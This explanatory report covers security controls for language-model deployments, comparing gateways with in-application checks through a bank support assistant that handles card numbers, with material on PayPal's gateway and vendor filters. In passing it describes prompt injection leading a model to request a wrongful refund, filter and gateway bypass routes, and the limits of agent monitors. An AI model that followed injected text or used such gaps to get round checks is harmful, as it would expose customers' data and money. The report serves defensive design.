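# Gateway-level and pipeline-level controls for securing language-model deployments

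## The path of a request and the places where data can be checked

Most companies that build products on large language models use models run by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their applications send text to the provider over the network and receive the model's text in return. Many organisations pass these calls through a gateway, a proxy server that sits between the applications and the providers and applies one central policy to the calls it receives. The gateway typically checks which application or employee is calling, which models that caller may use and how much the caller has spent. It may also run a content filter, software that inspects text and allows, blocks or alters it. Vendors often sell content filters as "guardrails".

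The pipeline is the application code around the model call that handles the user's input, fetches documents, assembles the prompt, runs tools, records what happened and stores the answer. A gateway-level control is a rule the gateway enforces on the requests and responses that pass through it. A pipeline-level control is a rule inside the application or its data stores, applied where software creates, fetches, uses or saves data. The distinction matters because a sensitive value can sit in several parts of the pipeline that the gateway has no connection to.

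### Why organisations built gateways

A single team using a single model has little need for a gateway, because it can store the vendor's key, write to the vendor's format and watch its own bill. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), who built PayPal's gateway, describe in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* how this arrangement fails in a company of that size. Long-lived keys spread across applications, with no central place to revoke them and no reliable way to connect a call with the person who authorised it. Code written for one vendor's format had to be changed before it could use another vendor's model. Costs accumulated under separate keys, outside any company-wide budget. Each application also handled logging, limits and data protection in its own way, so security staff had no single place to observe or control the traffic.

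For sensitive data, the relevant problem is that unevenness. Without a gateway, a bank with forty applications has to rely on forty teams to implement a new rule about card numbers correctly.

*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026), by Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues at the security vendor Neural Trust, describes three positions for a central check: in front of the application, between the application and its model providers or tools, and beside each service as a small companion process. The position determines which text the check can inspect. A check in front of the application receives the user's words before the application has copied them anywhere, but not the documents that the application fetches afterwards. A gateway between the application and the provider receives both, but only once the application has put them into a request.

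### A card number in a bank's support assistant

Suppose a signed-in customer tells the support assistant on her bank's website that a hotel charged her card twice. She types her full sixteen-digit card number and asks for a refund of the second charge. The number is personal data, or information that identifies a person (often called personally identifiable information, or PII), and is also covered by the card industry's security standards. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes those standards, says in its guidance *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* that a business adding AI to a payment system must still meet every requirement that applies to the data it stores, processes or transmits. Those requirements therefore apply to every copy of the number, including copies that nobody planned.

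The application saves the message in its conversation store and opens a trace. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for recording what software does, defines a trace as the record of one request's path and a span as the record of a single operation along that path. A log is a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. The trace of the customer's question will have a span for the document search, one for each model call and one for each tool.

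Whether those spans contain the card number depends on a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides separate optional fields for the messages sent to the model, the retrieval query, the tool's arguments and the tool's result, each with a warning about sensitive information. OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing software omit instructions, inputs and outputs by default. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Tracing* guide, the company turns tracing on by default for new sessions of the agents it hosts, and the traces show recorded model inputs and outputs, tool arguments and tool results. Suppose the bank's developers have turned content capture on because a trace without the conversation is little help when an answer goes wrong. The card number is now in both the conversation store and the trace, although no request has reached the gateway yet.

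Next the assistant must look up the bank's rules on duplicate charges. A retrieval pipeline is the part of an application that indexes documents, finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. The simplest design uses the customer's whole message, including the card number, as the search query. Many retrieval systems convert the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of stored passages. If an outside provider runs the embedding model, the card number leaves the bank before the application has assembled the prompt.

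The application then builds the prompt from the bank's instructions, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message. It sends the prompt to the gateway with the application's credential. The gateway may keep an invocation log, a record of the requests sent to a model and the responses received. Gateways differ in how much they store. Sasidharan and colleagues designed PayPal's usage records to hold the caller, the amount of text processed and the cost, and the component that reads message bodies to compute metrics does not store them. A gateway that logs the full text makes another copy of the card number, either before or after the filter, depending on the product's design.

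If no filter removes the digits, they reach the provider. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it. The same period applies to embedding calls. One of its main interfaces for model calls also stores response data for at least 30 days by default, and another keeps whole conversations until the business deletes them. A business can have its content excluded from the abuse-monitoring logs with OpenAI's prior approval.

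To look up the hotel charges, the model returns a tool call, a structured request that the application run a function. Here the function searches for transactions and takes the card number as an argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself; either the application's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The card number therefore goes into the tool's span and perhaps into the transaction database's own log. If an outside company operates the tool, that company receives the number too. OpenAI warns that third parties run the remote tool servers its models can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and that those parties' own retention policies govern the data.

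OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the application returns the tool's output to the model, in a new request that also contains the tool definitions, the original prompt and the model's tool call. The conversation therefore crosses the gateway a second time, and the card number appears in it at least twice, in the customer's message and in the tool arguments. It appears a third time if the database returned it with the transactions. A filter that inspected only the customer's latest message would miss the other occurrences. The application shows the customer the model's answer and saves it in the conversation store. If she asks a follow-up question, the application will normally send the whole history again.

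A week later she complains that the assistant refunded the wrong charge. To reproduce the fault, a developer exports the trace. OpenAI publishes a short command that downloads a session's traces to a file. It works for anyone whose key has the right read permission, provided the organisation has enabled export. The developer then loads the trace into a notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) and replays the conversation with his own provider key. The replay goes straight to the provider, so the gateway's rules do not apply to it.

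By this point the card number exists in all of these places:

| Copy | Who holds it | Does this text cross the gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversation | The bank's application | The application saves the message before any model call |
| Application trace | The bank, or the company that hosts its tracing tool | No |
| Retrieval query | The search system, and the provider of the embedding model if the bank uses one | Only if the bank routes embedding calls through the gateway |
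| Prompt | The application, while it handles the request | Yes, at every model call |
| Gateway log | The team or vendor that runs the gateway | Yes; the gateway writes this copy itself |
| Provider's logs and saved responses | The provider | Yes, on the way to the provider |
| Tool arguments and results | The transaction database, or an outside tool operator | The model's request and the returned result do; the exchange between application and tool need not |
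| Exported trace and notebook | The developer | No |
| Provider's logs of the replay | The provider, under the developer's key | No |

### What information each layer has

The gateway receives the full text of every model request from the applications that use it, along with the caller's credential. For the support assistant, that credential is the application's, not the customer's. PayPal's gateway likewise attributes traffic from business applications to the registered application. A filter at the gateway can recognise sixteen digits that look like a card number, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the number belongs to the customer who is asking or to someone else whose record a faulty search has pulled into the prompt.

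The application has the customer's login session, her permissions and the list of her accounts, and it can record which document each retrieved passage came from. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI inside companies, lists what a full record of origins would contain, including the identity and version of each source, the retrieval query, the ranking of results, any transformations, the tool calls and the human approvals. Much of that information exists only in the pipeline. Once the application has joined everything into one prompt, the prompt doesn't show which passage came from the public help pages and which came from an internal fraud manual, unless the application has labelled them.

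An application can send the gateway some of the information it has. PayPal's internal platforms, for example, can present signed tokens that name the employee they are calling for, which lets the gateway apply rules to that person. But the token does not show where the passages in the prompt came from.

Pipeline-level controls have the opposite weakness, because each one covers a single application and works only if that application's team has built it properly. Langfuse's *PII masking patterns for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that sells tracing software, describes the same trade-off for masking traces. Masking inside applications relies on every team setting it up correctly, while central rules have less information about what each field means. For example, an application's code can identify sixteen digits as a card number from the name of the field, but the same digits in the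 middle of a long prompt might be an order reference.

### Three aims that need different checks

A bank that wants to "protect card data" in its assistant may mean that the model provider should never receive card numbers, that card numbers should not remain in stored records, or that nobody should be able to misuse the assistant to move money. A control can achieve one of these goals without helping with the other two.

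To keep the number from the provider, the bank has to act before the request leaves for the provider, and the gateway is a natural place to do it. The gateway can use redaction, which removes or masks the value, or pseudonymisation, which replaces it with a surrogate that the system can later map back. Redaction would interfere with the transaction search, because the model would pass the tool a masked number. Pseudonymisation lets the search work if the gateway restores the real digits in the model's tool call before the application acts on it, but this puts the digits back in the pipeline, in the tool arguments and the tool's span. Neither method affects the copies that the application made before the model call.

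Stored records need their own controls. Langfuse notes that masking a trace does not change what the provider receives, and that a prompt can legitimately contain personal data that the stored trace omits. The company suggests masking trace data before it leaves the application, enforcing the same rule at the tracing server before storage, and then scanning for anything missed. It also suggests short retention periods to limit the damage from any data that gets through. The PCI Security Standards Council wants businesses to limit the sensitive data they give to AI systems, and also to keep logs that are, where possible, detailed enough to audit the prompts. These requests can appear to conflict, but a log that keeps the conversation and truncates the card number would largely satisfy both.

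The start of the pipeline may be the most effective place to act for these two aims. The Council suggests using payment tokens (stand-ins for a card number), single-use card numbers or truncated numbers wherever a system does not strictly need the full number. The bank's customer has already signed in, so the last four digits would usually be enough to identify her card. If the application shortened the number before it saved the message or opened the trace, every later copy, including the one in the developer's notebook, would hold only those four digits. This depends on software recognising the number however she types it, for example with spaces or split across two messages.

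Harmful actions, however, need not involve any sensitive text. Suppose the assistant also has a tool that issues refunds. The model might request a refund to the wrong account by mistake, or because of prompt injection, which is text in a prompt or retrieved document that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues list preventing tool actions that break policy as a separate security goal from keeping data confidential. A fraudulent refund request might contain only an amount and an internal account reference, so a filter that looks for card numbers would not flag it. The bank needs to check whether the account belongs to this customer, whether the hotel charged her twice, and whether the amount is within the limit for an automatic refund. The application and the payment system have the data to make these checks just before the tool runs.

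## What security theory says a single checkpoint can guarantee

In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out the conditions a checkpoint must meet before anyone can rely on it. They had shared mainframes in mind, but the conditions apply almost unchanged to a gateway and explain why it can protect some copies of the customer's card number and not others.

### Conditions for a reliable checkpoint

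In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer, but it worried that a legitimate user could write a program to read files above his clearance. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that makes this check must be tamperproof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

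Under the second requirement, Anderson wrote, any programs for which the system suspends the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that limit for most of the operating system, including when it read or wrote data on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the checking mechanism. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

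The same reasoning applies if a nightly job at the bank summarises complaints and calls the model provider with its own key. That job bypasses the gateway's check, so any guarantee about what the provider receives also depends on the job's code.

Anderson also described a case in which one checkpoint would be enough, even on the computers of the time. A query system could protect classified data if it checked every reference to the database and its users had no other way to use the machine. The Air Force would also have had to trust the people who built the system, and the bank would have to do the same. An application that can reach a model only through the gateway is in the same position as those users, but a developer with a notebook and his own provider key can bypass the gateway.

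Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the second requirement complete mediation, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They extend the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so it covers the developer who replays a customer's conversation to find a fault. They add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The bank's gateway identifies the support assistant reliably, but the assistant makes the same kind of request for every customer.

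Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage when a check is missing or wrong. If the bank's applications hold no provider keys, for example, a programming mistake cannot send a prompt around the gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because it can carry information from one user to another. A gateway is such a mechanism, and one that logs full prompts collects every application's sensitive text in one place. Designers who add a common checkpoint to achieve complete mediation therefore have reason to keep its functions few.

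### Why the position of a check matters

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to designing systems that do not trust anything merely because it is on the company network. It separates deciding whether to grant a request from carrying out the decision. In the policy decision point, a policy engine makes that decision and a policy administrator orders the connection opened or closed. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and carries out those orders.

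Rose and colleagues call the area behind an enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone is trusted because everyone has passed the security checkpoint. An enforcement point cannot apply further policies to traffic that has already passed it, so they recommend keeping trust zones small by placing enforcement points close to the resources they protect. They also warn that a gateway in front of a group of resources may be unable to protect each one individually.

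This separation means a central policy does not require a single checkpoint. The bank could keep its rules in one policy service and have the gateway, the search index, the tracing software and the refund tool all consult it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) recommends a similar design for language-model applications, because their policies apply to prompts, tools and stored memory as well as the model. Developers would place hooks, fixed points in the code that call an outside check, wherever they need to enforce a policy. The bank could then change a rule without rewriting the applications.

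An older argument about computer networks also favours checks near the data's origin and destination. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) observed that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. Their main example is copying a file between computers. Even if the network guarantees that every packet arrives intact, a disk or a program may damage the file before or after the transfer. The receiving application therefore has to read back the stored file and compare its checksum, a short value computed from the contents, with the original file's checksum. Once the application makes this check, a perfect network can speed up the transfer but gives no further assurance that the copy is correct.

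"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined its local networks. Programmers mistakenly assumed that these checks made transmission reliable, but the data had no protection while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, which their owners had to repair by hand from old listings. Likewise, a filter on the bank's link to its provider gives no assurance about the copies at either end.

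Saltzer and colleagues called their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and they saw some use for checks in the middle. If the network encrypts everything automatically, for example, a misbehaving program cannot expose information by sending it out unencrypted. But they distinguished this requirement from checking whether a particular user may see particular data, and held that neither mechanism could fully meet both. A gateway is well suited to the first kind of task, such as enforcing a uniform ban on sending card numbers to outside companies.

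### Testing for routes around the gateway

To test for complete mediation, the bank can draw its system as a directed graph. Each component, store or person that can hold data is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if data can move in that direction. The graph should include routes that company policy forbids but the technology allows.

A gateway *g* can protect a destination *t* from a data source *s* only if every path from *s* to *t* passes through *g*. A computer can check this by deleting *g* and all its arrows, then following the remaining arrows from *s*. Any path that still reaches *t* is a bypass. The check takes time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

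Guttman and Rowe, in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, proved a theorem that supports the test. A cut set is a group of channels such that every path from the source to the destination uses at least one of them. If the source discloses nothing to the cut set, it can disclose nothing to the destination. When the gateway lies on every path, the channels leaving it form a cut set. The theorem also covers a form of partial disclosure, which would suit a filter that lets through only the last four digits of a card number.

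Software can also use cuts to choose where to place checks. *Automating Security Mediation Placement* (King, Jha and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that traces information flow in Java programs and suggests the smallest sets of places where checks would block every unwanted path. The tool handled programs of 20,000 lines in under 100 seconds and reduced the number of locations a programmer had to consider by 90 per cent. Its suggestions resembled those of expert programmers 80 per cent of the time. When the smallest set contains several places, no single checkpoint can block every unwanted path.

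Passing the test is necessary for protection but not sufficient, because the check must also act before the destination writes the data. Splitting the gateway into an intake, a filter and a log shows this in the graph. If the log copies text from the intake, one path to the log avoids the filter. A gate that only observes has the same weakness. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools), discusses a trial mode that records the gate's decisions without enforcing them, which can expose gaps in coverage.

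The table applies the test to the support assistant. The source is the customer's message as the application receives it, except for the tool results, whose source is the transaction database.

| Where the card number ends up | Route that avoids the gateway's filter | Can the gateway protect this copy? | Where a check would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversation | Application → conversation store | No | In the application, before it saves the message |
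| Application trace | Application → tracing software | No | In the application, before it records the span |
| Retrieval query | Application → search system | Only from an outside embedding provider, and only if every embedding call uses the gateway | In the application, before the search |
| Prompt held by the application | Application → prompt | No | In the application, before it builds the prompt |
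| Gateway log | Gateway intake → log, if logging comes before filtering | Yes, if the filter runs first | In the gateway, before it writes the log |
| Provider's records of the assistant's calls | None, if the application has no other route to the provider | Yes | At the gateway |
| Tool arguments | None, if the application takes them only from the model's tool call | Yes, but a masked number would break the transaction search | In the application, by giving the model an internal card reference instead |
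| Tool results | Database → application | No | In the database query, by returning only the last four digits |
| Exported trace and notebook | Application → trace → notebook | No | Before the tracing system stores the trace, or at export |
| Provider's records of the replay | Application → trace → notebook → provider | No | Before the tracing system stores the trace, or by blocking direct calls to the provider |

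The last row also undermines the best result in the table. The gateway can protect the provider's records of the assistant's own calls, but the bank may actually want the provider never to receive a card number by any route. The destination is then the provider as a whole, and the developer's notebook can reach it without going through the gateway. The bank could remove the bypass by masking the trace, or by withdrawing developers' keys and blocking direct connections to the provider. It should then run the test again, since other paths may remain.

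The test works for harmful actions as well as for data. For actions, the source is any text that an outsider can influence, and the destination is the function that moves money. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs each kind of action its gate controls with a check that no other route bypasses the gate. For instance, an attempt to write files through a direct system function must either fail or pass through the same gate. These checks are part of the paper's security claim, which does not cover any route left outside the gate. The bank's refunds fail the test because the application calls the payment system directly.

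All of this depends on a complete diagram, because the test cannot find a path that includes a missing arrow. *ZeroGate* lists routes that a gate has to cover, including retries, alternative credentials, background jobs and direct calls through a vendor's software library.

### When the text does not contain the answer

Even when all traffic passes through a gateway, the gateway can lack the facts it needs. Suppose two customers ask the bank's assistant, "Why did the hotel charge me twice?" For both, the search returns the same note about a disputed payment, and the application builds an identical prompt. The note concerns the first customer's account, and the search returned it for the second customer only because of a fault.

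Both requests reach the gateway with the same text and the same application credential, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Allowing both lets the application disclose someone else's record, while blocking both refuses a customer who was entitled to an answer. A more capable filter has the same problem, because its input doesn't include the fact that distinguishes the two cases.

A little arithmetic shows what this costs. Among requests that look identical to the gateway, let *p* be the share in which the user had no right to the passage, and let *q* be the probability that the gateway allows such a request. Its error rate is

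*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

which can never fall below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If the search goes wrong once in 200 times, *p* is 0.005. The gateway then makes the fewest errors by allowing everything, and it catches none of the wrong disclosures.

*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that checks everything entering and leaving an agent's computer, reaches a similar conclusion about actions. A monitor that can only release or refuse must decide based only on what has happened so far. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that it cannot specify in advance, so it will err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks.

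*Kairos* therefore adds a third option, holding an action until the monitor can validate it. For example, it can apply a file change to a copy that only the agent sees. The bank could similarly hold a refund while the payment system checks the account. Holding helps less with disclosure to a provider, because the model cannot answer until it has the prompt, and the bank cannot take the text back afterwards.

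### If the application sends the missing facts

One reply is that the application could send the gateway the missing information. The bank's application could send a signed token, as PayPal's internal platforms do, and use it to name the customer. It could also label each passage with its source and the account it concerns. The gateway could then check the token against the labels, and the requests in the example would no longer look identical.

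This answers the argument, but it gives the bank more to trust. The token has to belong to the request that carries it, or a faulty application could attach one customer's token to another customer's prompt. *ZeroGate* requires the caller's identity to stay bound to the final message until it is sent, and cautions that a field naming the holder of a credential does not prove possession. The labels also have to be correct. A digital signature can show which program attached a label and that nobody has altered it since, but if the index lists the wrong owner for a document, the search code will sign the wrong label.

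Labels also have to stay attached to information as it is processed. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this problem in 1975 under the name "putting strings on information". They described ADEPT, a system that gave each new file the highest classification of anything used to create it. They considered such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. The same problem arises when a model summarises five passages. Under ADEPT's rule, an answer that drew on the bank's internal fraud manual would be too sensitive to show the customer, even if it revealed nothing from the manual. Without a rule of this kind, the label is lost when the model rewrites the text. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* requires software to preserve the record of origin when it stores, retrieves or summarises an agent's memory, and to refuse memory that has no label.

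By Anderson's reasoning, the login service, the index, the search code and the code that builds prompts are now all part of the security apparatus, and the gateway's decision can be no more reliable than they are.

Signed labels don't prevent a bypass either. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes that separate controls pass signed security information to one another and that a protected action require a valid permit. Its test program includes a direct route around the permit check, and the forbidden action went ahead when the test used that route, even though every signature and permit on the normal route remained correct. The program's core is 1,523 lines of code, so engineers could plausibly review all of it to meet Anderson's third requirement. But the test used no language model and fed the attacks in directly. A bank would also still have to verify the code that labels its real documents.

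The two customers in the example have a simpler remedy, because an application that can label a passage correctly can also leave it out of the prompt when the customer has no right to it. Labels are more useful for rules that the application shouldn't have to know, such as which providers may currently receive confidential documents. The gateway can apply such a rule to all forty of the bank's applications at once.

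### What the filter can recognise

A content filter that covers every path and has all the context must still detect forbidden text. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that systems grant access by explicit permission rather than refuse it by exclusion. A mistake in a permission rule tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in an exclusion rule tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed. Most content filters work by exclusion, because they pass all text except what they identify as forbidden.

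Baracaldo distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on machine-learning models and cannot guarantee success. A rule that removes sixteen-digit numbers in specified formats is hard enforcement, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A rule against revealing confidential business plans almost certainly needs a soft filter. A large neural network is far too big to analyse completely, so a soft filter does not meet Anderson's third requirement.

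*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, for some possible language models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and lacks access to its internals can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way, so the result does not show that filters must fail on the models companies buy today. But it does mean that no vendor can promise a fast outside filter that stops every harmful prompt for every possible model.

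## How gateways work in practice: a deployment report and product documentation

PayPal sends its language-model traffic through a gateway called Cosmos. In September 2026, Sasidharan and colleagues report, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications used it to reach over 100 models. It processed about 200 billion tokens a day. (A token is the unit in which providers measure text, usually a word or part of a word.)

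The engineers built Cosmos on Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and divided the work between two programs. A control service, separate from the proxy, makes decisions that require looking up information, such as who is calling and how much they have spent. A small program inside the proxy converts text between vendors' formats and counts tokens. By default, the control service never reads the model's answer, because a single streamed answer can arrive in thousands of pieces and the engineers did not want to delay each one by sending it to another program.

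### The steps in a model request

If the bank's support assistant sent its request through a gateway built like PayPal's, the control service would first authenticate the caller. PayPal's developers present a personal token tied to their corporate identity, and its business applications a credential tied to a registered application.

The control service then looks up the requested model in a registry that lists every model, where it runs, which formats it accepts and what it costs. The model's name is inside the request body, so the service has to receive the whole body before it can decide anything. If the registry is inconsistent, for example because a model is listed with a format that no converter supports, the gateway will not start.

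The control service then checks whether this caller may use this model. PayPal's rules name leaders in the organisation chart instead of teams, so people's access follows them when the company reorganises. A caller gets the same "not found or not available" reply for a model that doesn't exist and for one the caller may not use, which stops anyone from probing for unreleased models. The organisation-chart rules apply only to people, including those who act through an internal platform. PayPal governs a business application through its registration, so with this design the bank's gateway would apply the same access decision to every customer who used the assistant.

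The control service obtains the vendor's credential only after the access check, a step PayPal calls credential brokering. The service attaches the credential to the outgoing request and never returns it to the caller. The assistant's configuration file contains no vendor key, so leaking the file does not expose one. This applies the principle of least privilege and removes one way to bypass the gateway.

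The budget check comes next. For each person and each model, the gateway keeps a running total of spending for the day, week and month. If a budget with limit *L* covers several models, and *c*(*m*) is what the person has spent on model *m* in the current period, the gateway computes

*u* = (sum of *c*(*m*) over the models covered) / *L*

and refuses the request once *u* reaches 1. An employee with a $200 monthly limit on two models who has spent $150 on one and $50 on the other can use neither until the next month, but can still use models outside that budget. Because the gateway adds up the totals afresh for each request, a new budget applies at once to money people have already spent that month.

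The program inside the proxy then converts each message in the request into a common internal form, and from that into the vendor's format. Supporting a new format therefore takes one converter rather than one for every pair of formats. Vendors often add fields, and a converter could silently drop any it did not recognise, so PayPal's gateway counts and reports unrecognised fields. A content filter could likewise miss text whenever a vendor adds a new place to put it.

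Finally, the gateway writes a usage record. In an earlier design, the control service held these records in an in-memory queue and lost some when the queue filled up, a server shut down, or a caller disconnected early. The engineers moved the record to the proxy's access log, which has an entry for every request, including rejected ones and those that arrive while the control service is down. A proxy crash can now lose only the last few seconds of entries. The gateway also generates each request's identifier itself, so a caller cannot corrupt the records by reusing an old one.

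### Block, redact or pseudonymise

For applications that handle sensitive data, PayPal's gateway also inspects the text before it leaves the company. It can block a request that contains a card number, or send the request with the number redacted or pseudonymised. To pseudonymise the number, the gateway replaces it with a realistic surrogate in the same format, keeps the original for the duration of the request, and puts it back in the model's answer.

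PayPal sets the policy separately for each use case because applications differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. A tool that drafts advertisements doesn't need card numbers, so blocking requests that contain them would do little harm, but the bank's support assistant would be useless if it refused every customer who typed one.

Redaction can also prevent a model from doing its task. Sasidharan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to apply an age limit but receives a masked date. They consider pseudonymisation well suited to conversation because it preserves the format of each value. However, if a customer born in 2010 gets a surrogate birth date in 1985, the model will apply the age limit to the wrong age. Surrogates therefore work best for values that the model only has to copy, such as names and card numbers.

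When the customer asks a follow-up question, the assistant resends the conversation with the real card number in it, because the gateway restored the original values. The detector then has to find the number again.

The detector combines fixed patterns with a model that PayPal trained and runs on its own servers, so no outside company receives the text for inspection. Sasidharan and colleagues describe detection as probabilistic, with accuracy that varies by type of data, and say it reduces exposure but doesn't guarantee that no sensitive value gets out. They give no detection rates and describe inspection only for ordinary text requests. Voice calls take a different path, where the proxy forwards audio as it arrives, so a customer who reads her card number aloud would probably need protection elsewhere.

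### What the speed test measured

The engineers measured the delay the gateway adds by replacing the model provider with a dummy server that always took 110 milliseconds to answer. Simulated users sent up to 2,262 requests a second, more than twice the highest rate PayPal has recorded from a single application. The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and no more than 11 for 99 per cent of requests. No request failed, and doubling the load barely changed these delays.

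The measurement stopped when the provider's response began, so it excludes all work on the response, including translating streamed answers. All the simulated users shared one credential, which let the gateway authenticate them from memory. The steps listed for the test are authentication, model lookup, credential brokering and request rewriting. Sensitive-data inspection is not listed.

Figures from other products suggest that inspection would often take much longer than a gateway's other work. *About guardrails*, from the documentation of the open-source gateway agentgateway, lists under 1 millisecond for a pattern check and 50 to 200 milliseconds for a call to an outside moderation service. Cloudflare, a network company, estimates in a preview version of its *Usage considerations* that its model-based filter for harmful content adds about 500 milliseconds to a request. PayPal's 4 milliseconds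 is therefore the time taken by access control and routing, and a company that also wants a model to read every prompt should expect a longer delay.

### When part of the gateway fails

A check that fails closed stops the request when it cannot run, and one that fails open lets the request through. PayPal's engineers chose between the two for each component:

| What goes wrong | What PayPal's gateway does |
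|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | Rejects the request |
| The access check returns an error | Denies access |
| The spending check returns an error | Denies the request if PayPal is enforcing the limit; only logs the error if the limit is on trial |
| The sensitive-data check cannot finish | Does not send the request |
| The registry or policy is invalid at start-up | Refuses to start |
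| A new policy fails to load | Keeps using the last valid version |
| The metrics service is unavailable | Lets traffic continue |
| The caller disconnects during the answer | Still writes the usage record |

Access control and data protection fail closed because, as Sasidharan and colleagues argue, a rule that silently stops applying during an outage is not a rule. Measurement fails open so that a broken dashboard cannot stop the company's work. In the policy-loading row, keeping the last valid version avoids an outage, but if the bank urgently tightened a rule and the update failed to load, the old rule would stay in force. PayPal's control panel shows administrators both the version they have saved and the version the gateway is enforcing.

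A gateway that fails closed must be reliable, because an outage of the control service stops every model call that depends on it. PayPal reports 99.999 per cent availability by its internal measure, which would amount to about five minutes of downtime a year. Centralisation also concentrates risk, which Sasidharan and colleagues list among their system's main limitations. The gateway obtains credentials for every provider, so an attacker who took it over could reach all of them. Attackers have already targeted products of this kind.

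### Which text a filter inspects

Most companies will buy a filter or adopt an open-source one, and the product's documentation is often the best public information about it. Documentation describes how a product should behave but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. It is more reliable about what a filter doesn't cover, because a vendor has little reason to claim falsely that its filter ignores a field.

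Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents several such gaps. Its Bedrock service runs models from several companies and offers a filter for about thirty built-in types of personal data, from names to passport numbers. Customers can set the filter to block a request, mask the value with a label, or only report what it found. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the filter evaluates only text and skips three fields that agents depend on: the arguments the model generates for a tool, the results the application returns from the tool, and the tool definitions.

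In the bank's support assistant, the filter would mask the card number in the customer's message. The transaction search might then return the same number, and the application would send the search results to the model unfiltered. The bank would have to remove the number in the database query or in the application. AWS also warns that its invocation log keeps the original request even when the filter has masked part of it.

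Bedrock's filter recognises a card number even when only the last four digits are present. If the bank truncated card numbers, as the card industry advises, and also set this filter to block, the filter might block the truncated numbers too.

Other products check different fields. By default, agentgateway checks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the conversation and tool results, but not tool arguments. An operator can add tool arguments, but masking them sometimes breaks the structured format the tool expects. Setting the fields to check replaces the default list, so an operator who lists only tool arguments accidentally turns off checks on the default fields. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes a filter that scans tool arguments and results wherever they appear in the body of a request or response.

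*AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, states that the product removes system prompts before passing text to nearly all of its filters. Many applications put retrieved documents in the system prompt. If the bank did so, a customer record that the search wrongly retrieved would reach the model unchecked by those filters.

Gateways often fail to inspect images and files as well. Cloudflare's data filter does not decode images or attachments embedded in a request as encoded text, so a photograph of a bank card sent this way would pass. API7, which makes a gateway called AISIX, states that its filters do not apply to file uploads or downloads and that its usage records do not show that a check was missing. A reviewer could easily assume from those records that the gateway had inspected the files. agentgateway runs no filters on embedding requests, so routing the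 bank's retrieval queries through it would not by itself protect them.

### When the filter runs, and who runs it

Even a filter that inspects the right text can act too late. TrueFoundry's gateway makes any changes to a prompt, such as masking, before it contacts the model. But it can run checks that only approve or reject a prompt while the model request is under way, and it cancels the request if a check fails. This saves time and may be good enough against prompt injection, because the gateway can withhold the answer. But the provider has already received the prompt, so masking is the better choice for a bank that wants to keep card numbers from the provider.

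Cloudflare's gateway can save answers and reuse them for identical requests, and it does not scan a saved answer again. If the bank tightened its policy, customers could still receive answers that had passed the old policy until the saved copies expired.

The filter may itself send text to another company. TrueFoundry's built-in personal-data filter, for example, uses a Microsoft service. Hirata's *Enforce Content Policies at the Gateway with AI Gateway Guardrails* describes a filter for the open-source MLflow gateway that asks a language model whether text breaks a policy written in plain English. The operator chooses the model, and if an outside provider runs it, the bank sends that provider the card number before the filter can block it.

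### Streamed responses

Chat applications usually stream answers, showing the text as the model produces it. This makes filtering difficult, because a filter needs enough text to make a judgement, but the customer has already read whatever the gateway has released. Vendors handle this problem in very different ways.

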